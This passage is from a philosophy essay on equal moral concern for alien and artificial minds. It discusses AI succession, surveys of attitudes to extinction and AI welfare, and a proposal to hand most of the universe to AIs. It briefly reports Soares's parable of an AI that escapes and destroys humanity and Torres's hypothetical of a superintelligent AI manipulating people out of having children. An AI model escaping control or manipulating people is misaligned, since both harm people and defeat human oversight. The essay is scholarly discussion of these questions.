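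In her 1991 article *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a villain has pushed a fat man off a cliff above a sunbather. If the man lands on her, he will survive but crush her to death. She can save herself only by moving her awning, which will deflect him to his death. Thomson thinks she may move it. The man would violate her right not to be killed if he landed on her, so he has no right to be allowed to.

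Michael Otsuka rejected this in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). The falling man has no control over what his body does, so Otsuka thinks killing him is as hard to justify as killing an innocent bystander to save oneself. On McMahan's account, a person becomes liable to defensive killing by being morally responsible for a wrongful threat, even if she isn't much to blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control may be liable because, unlike the falling man, she chose to do something she knew carried some risk.

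On Thomson's view, then, humans may destroy the sleeping pebble-sorters. Otsuka's argument implies that humans may not, and McMahan's account doesn't make the sleepers liable to be killed. On McMahan's account, even pebble-sorters who were awake and attacking might not be responsible for the attack if their minds could not treat a human's death as a reason to stop. Strangely, their alien values would then make it harder to justify killing them.

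Humans would then need another justification for defending themselves. Perhaps everyone is permitted to put their own life ahead of an innocent stranger's when only one can live. A sentientist can accept this permission, as long as pebble-sorters have it too and humans may also use it against innocent humans. The permission becomes less convincing as the number of sleepers grows, and many people would hesitate to kill trillions of them.

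### What a successor could not replace

The remaining replies concern what would be missing once humans were gone. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with slightly better ones. He distinguished caring about a valuable thing from caring about how much value the world contains. Someone who would burn a good painting whenever a slightly better one became available doesn't really care about the painting, and the same may be true of someone who would exchange humanity for a slightly happier civilisation.

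Samuel Scheffler makes a similar point in a passage that Torres quotes. He thinks that to value something is partly to want it to last, so the prospect of extinction shocks people partly because so much of what they value, including singing, friendship and jokes, would end with us. Successors might have their own jokes, but someone who loves a particular tradition of human comedy wants that tradition to last.

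Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes him as locating this value in capacities such as complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. Frick thinks we can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it, so he can want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns compares this to treasuring the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting a second one. But because people die, she thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing, so preserving it requires creating some new people.

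She raises a more serious problem for any view that values humanity for what humans can do. On such a view, if machines could do the same things, we would have no reason to mind being replaced by them. Her answer, borrowed from Williams, is that it matters to us that humans make the art and the discoveries. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans going extinct.

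If Finneron-Burns means that a world of happy successors would be no better than a dead one, she goes too far, because the successors' lives would be good for them. Cohen's idea is compatible with this and also explains what would be lost. Parents who lose a child and later have another can love the second completely and still know that it hasn't replaced the first.

Samuel answers Faggella much as Williams might have. She writes in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". As with Williams's appeal to loyalty, successors could make the same argument, since they would presumably be valuable to themselves.

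Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position between preservation and replacement. They think humans collectively have intrinsic value, and they propose preparing robot heirs in case climate change or an incurable virus wipes out humanity. The plan makes sense if a successor could preserve part of what makes humanity valuable. But if it could preserve all of it, there would be little reason, apart from the deaths, to prefer that humans survive.

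People use the word "humanity" in different senses, which can hide the disagreement about extinction. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a machine that killed every human. Torres warns that two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction even though one would welcome a future without Homo sapiens and the other would be appalled by it.

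Even if humanity is irreplaceable, it may not need much of the universe. Shiller suggests keeping small communities of humans for the sake of diversity and giving most resources to artificial beings. A token population might satisfy someone who wants only to preserve the species, but Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. Such a community, with its own music and science, might need only a small part of a galaxy, but in variant C it might need most of the planet. The pebble-sorters could also say that their own civilisation was irreplaceable.

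### If humanity dwindles by choice

Now suppose nobody attacks anyone. Couples freely decide to have only one child, so each generation is half the size of the one before, and gentle pebble-sorters gradually settle the empty cities. Starting from eight billion, the human population would fall below 40,000 after eighteen generations, or about 540 years. Torres reports that estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000.

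Nobody has died early or had their rights violated, so the first two replies no longer apply. Torres holds, with some qualifications, what the paper calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On this view, nothing has gone wrong if the choice was really free.

The choice to stop having children might not be free. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone that having children is wrong. People may have decided for themselves if it uses good arguments, but if it manipulates them, it wrongs them, and the appeal to rights applies after all. Even without manipulation, a few dozen people might still want children when everyone else has stopped. If their group is too small to survive, their line will end against their will, although nobody has wronged them.

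The last generations could also suffer. Scheffler argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would stop caring about much of what gives their lives value. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, allows that creating some new people might be justified to make the end less miserable for the last generation. Shiller expects artificial progeny to provide company, which might help if people could see them as heirs. Pebble-sorters would be harder to see that way, since a composer might find little comfort in leaving her symphonies to creatures that cared only whether the number of notes was prime.

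The replies from Cohen, Scheffler and Frick apply fully here, since human singing and friendship would end as completely as they would in a war. But the replies probably don't show that anyone must have children. People have a strong claim to decide that for themselves, and the replies give them at most a reason to hesitate before choosing not to. They also give societies a reason to make parenthood easier, and everyone a reason for regret if humanity ends anyway.

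Loyalty to humans could provide a similar reason. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Even if he is right about the distant future, that gives us little reason to hasten extinction now.

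### Whether the objection refutes equal concern

Sidgwick found it self-evident that equal goods matter equally, but he also thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Torres). He thought so because he wanted as much happiness as possible, and extinction without a successor would prevent all future human happiness. His theory leads to indifference to extinction only if equally happy beings take our place.

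People who reject Sidgwick's theory can also be untroubled by extinction. In an earlier article that Torres quotes, Finneron-Burns considers Scanlon's contractualism, which doesn't add up welfare. She concludes that if a principle allowing extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, so the extinction would not be wrong. Indifference to extinction therefore neither requires equal concern nor follows from it.

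At most, the objection refutes the theory that combines all five premises, and some of that theory's defenders will accept the conclusion. Shiller suspects that people resist replacement because of a bias like the one that makes them favour their own sex or race. This may be true of some people, but Cohen's reason for preserving humanity isn't biased towards our own species, because it would also be a reason to preserve pebble-sorters.

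A sentientist who thinks only welfare and rights matter can oppose a violent takeover but may see no loss if humans voluntarily let happier beings replace them. If she thinks it would be a loss, she must also value humanity's survival for its own sake or be loyal to her own kind. She can do either and still think a pebble-sorter's toothache matters as much as a human's.

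## Whether concern for alien beings requires wanting their aims to succeed

A pebble-sorter in pain has a claim to relief on most of the views so far, but that doesn't mean anyone should be glad to see it cover a galaxy in heaps of pebbles. In a 2018 essay on a version of this problem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs (AIs that are not trying to do what the people they serve want) would still make good use of the universe.

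### Deserving compassion and wanting good things

Christiano distinguishes between whether an AI is a moral patient, for example because it can suffer, and whether it has preferences whose satisfaction people would regard as morally desirable. An AI could have either property. A pebble-sorter is a moral patient but seems to lack such preferences. An unfeeling machine that worked to fill planets with happy creatures would have them without being a moral patient.

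Christiano thinks the second property matters more for the long-run future. Suppose one pebble-sorter gained control of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars and lived there in perfect contentment. Its contentment would count as much as a human's, but it would be only one life, and the rest of the galaxy would contain only pebbles. The unfeeling machine would leave good lives around every star. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano also considered an AI whose favourite objects turned out to be conscious. He doubted that this would produce much of value, because nobody would be trying to make the objects' experiences good.

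His argument is less convincing for a galaxy with trillions of pebble-sorters. If they enjoy sorting, their enjoyment could add up to a great deal even though none of them aims at it. But it might not last, because pebble-sorters who care only about heaps have a reason to build unfeeling machines that sort faster, and to give those machines the resources their own children would have used.

Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse whether AIs deserve sympathy with whether their aims are good, and that in arguing for AIs' welfare they will also argue that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. He expects this confusion to get worse once companies can design AIs to attract sympathy. A machine with worthless aims might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted that it deserved sympathy would look like a monster. He acknowledges that people can also terribly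 mistreat creatures that do deserve sympathy.

### The ten per cent gamble

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He is asking mainly about the use of distant stars and galaxies and leaves aside what happens to people on Earth.

This test is demanding. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble, with a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second, is worth 90. A pebble-sorter future worth 60 would be far better than extinction but would still fail the test. The threshold rises if other civilisations would eventually settle the space that our extinction left empty. If the future they made were worth 40, the gamble would be worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100, or 94, and an AI that took all the space and did nothing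 worthwhile with it would be worse than extinction.

Christiano guessed in his essay that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building them. If people stood to lose 80 points out of 100, for example, they would get back 20. He said more thought could move his estimate down to 0% or up to more than 90%. That range is too wide for the 25% to be much evidence for anything, but it explains why he called the choice of successors his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

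Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. He sees building a good successor as a backup in case alignment proves too difficult.

### Children, corporations and neighbours

Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects they are thinking of AIs as children. He says it would be just as accurate to think of AIs as corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit, or some strange remnant of it, though he considers neither comparison remotely accurate. The comparison with corporations is still a useful corrective, because people build corporations and they do useful work, but nobody would value their success for its own sake.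 Pebble-sorters have aims as odd as a corporation's and feelings like a child's, so neither comparison fits them.

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want them to help him if their situations were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth ruined the people of Alpha Centauri for Earth's benefit. Humans have power over unaligned AIs because humans got here first and can decide not to build them. If using that power carried a serious risk of extinction, he thinks a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control.

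He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as humanity. To create that symmetry, he imagines people simulating an Earth-like planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing it the real world and letting it take over. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own home and gain one in another civilisation's universe, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

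Selfish civilisations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world and never giving one away. Christiano therefore proposes that the simulators test each civilisation and release only those that would have given a world away in their place. If one in ten passed, the simulators would need about ten attempts to find one. He adds that the simulators might be in a simulation themselves, with someone testing their generosity. He calls the idea "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical as a way to make an AI. The testing alone might be as difficult as alignment, since it requires predicting what aliens would do with real power.

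The golden rule may also support less than a full handover. If pebble-sorters ruled the galaxy, a human would want them to leave her alive, treat her pain and give her somewhere to live. She would not expect them to give up sorting and build concert halls on every planet. By the same rule, she owes pebble-sorters relief from pain and some room for their heaps. She may owe them much more if the alternative is a gamble with everyone's survival, as in Christiano's example.

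### An empty future by a generous standard

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about successors with alien aims. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagines a critic who calls this provincial and describes a galactic civilisation of agents who are nothing like humans but find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome such a civilisation but doesn't think we would get one by default. One of his examples is an agent that has every human value except a dislike of monotony, which might find the one experience it rated highest and repeat it for ever.

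Soares and Yudkowsky value the flourishing of weird alien civilisations, a standard they call cosmopolitan. They think most possible minds would produce terrible futures even by this standard, because those minds don't care whether anyone else flourishes. People who want a varied universe therefore can't give all of it to a mind that will use it for one thing, just as a tolerant society can't hand power to a party that will abolish tolerance. Soares and Yudkowsky also wouldn't want to fix 21st-century human values in place for ever. They would even accept some minds with no interest in variety or sentience coming into existence one day, provided these lived among many others and couldn't kill their neighbours.

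Soares illustrates the danger with a parable about an engineer who finds it reassuring that an AI's values will be complex. The AI escapes, burns humanity and several young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human because the AI acquired its drives in training, and hardly any two say the same thing. But there is no audience and the AI never had any feelings, so all the complexity the engineer hoped for is worthless.

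### Why Barnett sees no clear difference

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), by contrast, Barnett argues that for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare, the value of aligning AI is unclear and plausibly about neutral. He thinks a conscious AI could get real satisfaction from a paperclip, as a person may from a luxury wristwatch, and that this satisfaction would count even if the paperclip were pointless.

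He also doubts that only aligned AIs would be conscious. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. He expects unaligned AIs to learn many human ideas about value, because companies train AIs largely on human writing.

One objection is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and aligned AIs would help them do it. Barnett answers that few humans are utilitarians. Most of the conscious animals that people bring into existence are raised for food, and people prefer to preserve wild habitats rather than intervene to reduce the suffering there. He expects a human future to consist mostly of consumption by the people then alive. Whether the machines supplying them were conscious would depend on which kind was cheaper, as it would in a future run by AIs.

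This underestimates what a small minority could do. Suppose humans use 99 of every hundred stars for ordinary consumption, which produces one unit of welfare per star as a by-product. They use the last star to create good lives on purpose, which produces a thousand units. The total is 1,099, against 100 for AIs that only consume. But if the AIs use two stars in every hundred to create good lives, their total is 2,098. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the comparison may depend almost entirely on how many members of each civilisation care about other beings' welfare. Barnett thinks AIs might care more than humans do. If nobody knows which would care more, the two futures could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a utilitarian shouldn't treat them as roughly equal.

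Barnett's point about training is a good reply to claims about most possible minds, since companies don't pick minds at random. But the puppets in Soares's parable are also the product of training on human material, and they resemble people just enough to be recognisable. So Soares and Barnett could agree that an AI would pick up something from its training data but disagree about whether that would be enough. The parable isn't evidence that it would fall short, and Barnett's argument doesn't show how close to human values an AI would have to get.

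Barnett's conclusion also applies only to people who judge outcomes by adding up welfare. He thinks aligning AI is clearly valuable for anyone who cares about people alive today, because AIs that shared human preferences would want to keep them alive.

### What to look for in a successor

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander prefers AI successors that are conscious, curious, distinct individuals who care about art, science and philosophy. He thinks a universe without consciousness might be a total loss, and that millions of copies of one program might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Some science would come automatically, because even a paperclip maximizer needs physics, but music might not. Alexander thinks music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI optimised for one goal might have no use for it.

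He also considers the hope that humans will merge with AIs, which would make the choice of successor less stark, but he thinks this won't happen by default. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now adding a human doesn't help.

Pebble-sorters do surprisingly well on Alexander's list. They are conscious, their violent disagreements show that they are individuals, and some of their old heaps were works of art. They also understand prime numbers, at least in practice. They do less well on curiosity, because they seem to have little interest in anything other than heaps.

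A sentientist might object that only the first feature matters much. If successors lived happily without music, they would be no worse off for lacking it. Alexander could answer that a future can be good for its inhabitants and still lack things worth having, as people who value art for its own sake already believe.

### The Babyeaters

The discussion so far has treated the aliens as having one set of interests and one set of aims. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes a species in which some members' deepest values require the suffering of others. A human starship meets the Babyeaters, whose ethics centre on eating most of their own children. They are rational and willing to discuss these ethics. Carlsmith emphasises that the children are conscious and suffer.

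A human who says she cares about the Babyeaters has to say whether she means the children or the adults, because rescuing the children defeats the aim the adults care about most, and wanting that aim to succeed means wanting more children to suffer. She can count the adults' disappointment as a real harm and still side with the children, who lose their lives and greatly outnumber those who survive to adulthood. The survivors' later approval of the practice doesn't change this, because they cannot speak for the children who were eaten.

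Opposing the Babyeaters' practice of eating their babies doesn't require contempt for everything else they value. Carlsmith points out that the humans in the story look for a way to save the babies while preserving the rest of the culture.

The ship then meets the Super Happy People, who want to abolish suffering and propose to alter human minds to do it. Readers who wanted to stop the Babyeaters may be dismayed to find the same reasoning applied to themselves. Adults can say that their own pain is their own business, but human children also suffer, and they haven't consented to it. The difference in degree is important, since a grazed knee is far less serious than being eaten. The remedies also differ, because rescuing the Babyeaters' children leaves their minds as they were, whereas the Super Happy People would change what humans are. Someone who cares about suffering can accept better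 anaesthetics from the Super Happy People without letting them alter human minds.

### Tolerance without endorsement

Carlsmith gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, but he doesn't think they are all that matters. A pure preference utilitarian, who wants only to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, would have to help sadists as well as sorters. Carlsmith thinks pure preference utilitarianism fails partly for that reason.

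Much of Carlsmith's essay is about what people may do to agents whose aims they find pointless. He imagines a man waking up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers who never suffer, though they aren't very happy either. The man has the power to take over and convert their factories to something more worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks the man should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps move to another planet. If they were torturing someone, the man would have a reason to intervene, because Carlsmith doesn't think privacy or property protects torture.

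Carlsmith then returns to his sect of humans who like paperclips and supposes that they become the most powerful group on Earth. They break no rules and cheat nobody, and everyone else keeps a large and secure place to live, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential". But distant galaxies don't belong to humans, so he thinks losing them would be more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded.

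Humans could likewise heal pebble-sorters, trade with them and respect their quarries, while still hoping that most of the galaxy goes to something better.

Carlsmith would go further and give some AIs a say. He considers a proposal of Yudkowsky's in which programmers with a powerful AI use it to carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than their own wishes. If fairness requires them to include all humans, Carlsmith thinks it plausibly also requires them to include any AIs that are moral patients and already live among us. The programmers might want to exclude these AIs because their values would make the future worse by human standards. But many humans' values would make the future worse by the programmers' standards, so the same reasoning could leave the programmers ruling alone. This is a good argument for including pebble-sorters who are already here, but not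 for creating more of them.

He admits that tolerance isn't enough for a good future. Groups could all respect one another's property while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared. For those things to last, someone who cares about them needs enough power to preserve them.

### Dividing space between value systems

Groups that want different things from the universe might each take part of it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes such a division. It is a personal guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where the blogger was a visiting scholar. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and use them however they liked. AIs that reason carefully about ethics would decide what to do with the rest.

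The division could suit both sides because most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about galaxies nobody will reach for a very long time. Those galaxies contain nearly all the available resources, so someone whose moral goal is to create as many good lives as possible would lose little by leaving the solar system alone.

Under this proposal, AIs would take charge only after passing tests of alignment, philosophical ability and stable preferences, and showing good judgement on smaller decisions. They would then pursue whatever is objectively best. If nothing is objectively best, they would look for a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after careful reflection, giving each theory influence in proportion to its support. The proposal would not give pebble-sorters a region to fill with heaps, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be extremely bad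 to hand control to an AI with alien values.

The post's guess is that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that an unguided future, the predicted result without a handover, would have less than 10% of the compromise's value, or less than 1% of the best world's. Christiano is more hopeful about human control because he expects people to use an aligned AI to become wiser. Bentham's Bulldog replies, in effect, that people already have moral philosophers and rarely consult them. If that pessimism is right, a mediocre successor might compare quite well with humanity, though both would fall far short of what was possible.

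A similar division might still work between humans and actual pebble-sorters. In Soares's parable, humans would look obsessive to a being that wanted titanium cubes, because we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never spare one for cubes. A galaxy is a small share of the universe, and giving one to the pebble-sorters would let them build a vast number of heaps. The loss would matter little to humans who want a good life near home, but more to those who want as many happy lives as possible, because each galaxy could have contained trillions of them. The second group might still accept the deal if they would lose more by fighting over the galaxy, or if they thought the pebble-sorters had a fair claim to it.

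Any such deal needs a rule about suffering that applies everywhere, because the Babyeaters' children would still suffer if their species had a galaxy of its own. The pebble-sorters would be much easier to live with, since sorting pebbles hurts nobody. But the deal also requires enough room, and in variant C there is only one planet, half of which may be too little for either species to flourish.

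## What people judge when humans and other minds conflict

Many of the arguments so far depend on claims about what most people think. Steinbock relies on people's reaction to a charity that feeds children and dogs in the order they arrive, and Kagan thinks that most people who seem to favour humans actually favour persons. Psychologists have tested some of these claims by asking people to choose between humans and animals, to judge human extinction, and to say what humans would owe to artificial minds. Their results are evidence of which moral views people commonly hold and how easily rewording a question changes them, but not of whether those views are justified.

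### Humans and animals

In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed a Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire that measures how far someone gives individuals different moral worth because of their species. In five studies with students and online samples of the general public, they found that speciesism is a stable attitude that varies widely between people. Caviola reports in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a summary for an Oxford ethics blog, that people with higher scores were more likely to help dogs than pigs when choosing between two charities. They were also more willing to spend time helping homeless people than helping to establish basic rights for chimpanzees.

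The researchers also asked whether people would rather help a chimpanzee or a human with a severe mental disability. People were much more willing to help the human, even if they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. In his argument from atypical humans, Singer asks what could justify that choice. The result doesn't provide a justification, but it suggests that people aren't simply trying to relieve the most suffering and misjudging who can suffer more.

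Speciesism also correlated with racism, sexism and homophobia. Caviola calls the research purely descriptive, but adds that this link might make us question whether speciesism is wrong too. The correlation is weak evidence that it is. Someone with little sympathy for outsiders might be racist and also put his own children first, but that wouldn't make putting one's children first a prejudice.

In a later project, *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues separated the effect of species from that of mental capacity. They ran six studies with 2,217 participants and described some of the animals as having mental capacities equal to the humans' or more advanced. Most participants still gave priority to the humans, whether the description applied to particular individuals or to what was typical of the species. Participants gave individuals with greater mental capacity some extra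 moral weight, but thought capacity mattered more for animals than for humans.

These results count against Kagan's account of what people care about, because someone who favoured only persons would have no reason to prefer a human to an equally capable animal. Kagan could reply that participants didn't really believe in such an animal, or didn't imagine it as self-conscious.

Many participants thought that all individuals, not only humans, should put their own species first, an attitude that resembles Williams's loyalty to one's species. Some also tended to see humans as having superior value in an absolute sense, as Caviola and his co-authors put it. Either attitude would favour the human in variant B. But if the doctor were a pebble-sorter, someone with the first attitude would expect the doctor to treat the pebble-sorter, while someone with the second would think that doing so was a mistake.

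According to *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, people also think humans deserve more protection than animals even when the humans cannot suffer and arguably have no interests left. This fits Diamond's observation that people do not eat their dead. Sentientism may still be true, but it poorly describes how most people decide whom to protect.

### Children's choices and emotional prompts

In two studies with 622 participants, Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults to choose between saving humans and saving animals in a series of dilemmas. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one human. Researchers in Poland have since replicated the finding, according to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*.

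The adults' preference is far stronger than a tie-breaker, but it doesn't measure how they weigh pain. The dilemmas were about lives, and even Singer thinks an ordinary adult human usually loses much more by dying than an animal does. An adult who saved the human for that reason might still give equal weight to a human's toothache and a dog's.

In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola and Wilks (2025) tested whether the difference between children and adults depends on how they value intelligence. Participants came from two Western cultures and judged humans and monkeys whose cognitive capacities varied. Children again put humans first less often than adults did, whatever the individuals' capacities. Participants also tended to favour the more capable individual of either species, though this tendency was less robust in children.

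Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more than animals. The view could still be true, since children also have to learn to keep promises to people they dislike. But the conclusion makes Panickssery's claim that biology has hardwired us to strongly prefer humans harder to defend. A weaker preference might still be innate, or a strong one might develop with age.

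*Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020), which reports studies with 3,288 participants, found that adults put humans ahead of animals less often when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. But emotional thinking also made them more likely to put dogs ahead of other animals. The researchers' explanation is that people like animals, especially dogs, but on reflection give humans a higher moral status. If so, an appeal to emotion might help pebble-sorters that people find charming, but not ugly ones in the same pain.

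### How bad people think extinction would be

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to test whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then judged which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%.

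Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who thinks mainly about the long-term future will choose the second, because people could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people unable to have children but didn't kill them. A third version reminded participants of the long-term consequences. A fourth told them that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way". The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students, who saw only the first and last versions. These are the percentages who chose the second difference, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

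| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every increase over the standard question was statistically significant except the one for American adults in the version about having no more children. The responses varied so much between versions that it would be misleading to call either answer the popular view of extinction. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths unless prompted to think about the future, and the results fit that explanation well.

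The experiment doesn't test whether people would accept a nonhuman successor. The happy people in the very good future were human, and participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. They may have wanted happy lives to continue, or they may have wanted humans or human culture in particular to survive.

In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. The argument that a happy successor could make up for human extinction depends on the answer being yes. An average can hide strong disagreement, but this one doesn't suggest that the public finds that answer obvious.

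Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, while between 6% and 9% said it would be good. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. So they don't seem to share Torres's equivalence view that the badness of extinction depends only on how humanity dies out.

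Their answers about priorities were less consistent. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the researchers asked the second sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Some of this difference may come from surveying different people, but it is also easier to call something the highest priority when the question doesn't mention other issues.

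### Concern for artificial minds

Surveys about AI often have the same problem of leaving out what humans might lose. In 2021, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked 1,232 US adults about AIs that can feel. About 75% agreed that such AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the set of beings that people think matter morally. Neither question mentioned any loss to humans. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) call the level of concern for AI welfare in 2021 and 2023 surprising.

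*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the institute's third survey. In late 2024, the researchers questioned 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, an online platform that many psychologists use. In the representative sample, 17% thought that sentient AIs already existed and 66% supported a ban on developing them, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Among Prolific participants, the figures were 11% and 57%. Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI, which is a reason for caution about other studies that use the platform, including the American ones by Coleman and colleagues. The institute ran another survey in 2025, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026).

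Support for a ban doesn't show whose interests people have in mind. Some might want to spare the AIs from suffering, and others to spare humans from making sacrifices for them.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about moral status in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. Both groups were largely divided over whether humans should protect the welfare of AIs with subjective experience for the AIs' own sake, a question close to whether such AIs are moral patients. Support for protecting them was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Strong majorities, however, thought these AIs should treat others well and be accountable for their actions.

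Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. Sebo and Long suggest a threshold closer to one in a thousand.

Support is lower for giving AI legal rights. The news site The Lion (2026) reports in *Poll* that, in a June 2026 survey of 2,585 Americans, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These answers are compatible with the earlier support for respecting sentient AIs, because the choice was about AI in general, and someone can respect a being without wanting it to have legal rights.

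AI suffering also ranked last among 16 concerns about AI in a Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*. The newsletter suggests this may be because most people doubt that AI can suffer, or because they believe it could suffer but don't care. Only the second explanation would be evidence about how people treat suffering in a mind unlike their own.

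Experimenters can try to remove the doubt by describing a more convincing mind. *AI Prejudice is on the Rise*, a post by an advocate for AI welfare, describes an experiment by Ladak and Caviola in which people imagined an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with an AI colleague. Her behaviour, appearance and functioning were indistinguishable from a human's, yet participants rated her about as conscious as an ant. The post treats this as prejudice, but many participants apparently didn't believe that she felt anything, so their answers aren't evidence that they would ignore her pain if they believed it was real.

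The post also describes an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Participants who learned that the robots died from overwork in dangerous conditions rated them as less able to understand that they were being harmed. If that result is reliable, people may attribute less feeling to a being when its suffering would be inconvenient.

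### An experiment with pebble-sorters

None of these studies varies a being's values while keeping its suffering fixed. *Humans first* comes closest because its experiments give the animal mental capacity equal to or greater than the human's, but they vary species, not values. Participants' preference for a human over a monkey could therefore come from loyalty to their own species, a sense of shared values, or both.

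Researchers could run a better test by describing a hospital with one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain. The first patient would always be an ordinary human. The second would differ between groups of participants: another ordinary human, a human who cares only about heaps of pebbles, an alien with ordinary human aims, or an alien who cares only about heaps of pebbles. Participants could choose to treat either patient or toss a coin.

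Suppose 5% of participants favoured the first patient over another ordinary human, 15% over the human who loved pebbles, 60% over the alien with human aims and 70% over the pebble-sorter. Strange values would then add only ten percentage points for either species, while being an alien would add 55. If the figure for the alien with human aims were 20% instead, most of the preference against pebble-sorters would come from the combination of an alien body and alien values. (All these figures are invented.)

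The researchers would have to check that participants believed the pains were equal. They couldn't simply exclude everyone who didn't, because people who dislike the pebble-sorter may also be the most likely to doubt its pain. They would do better to ask about the pain both before and after mentioning the shortage of medicine. They should also ask whether participants expect the pebble-sorter to be dangerous, in case fear explains their choice.

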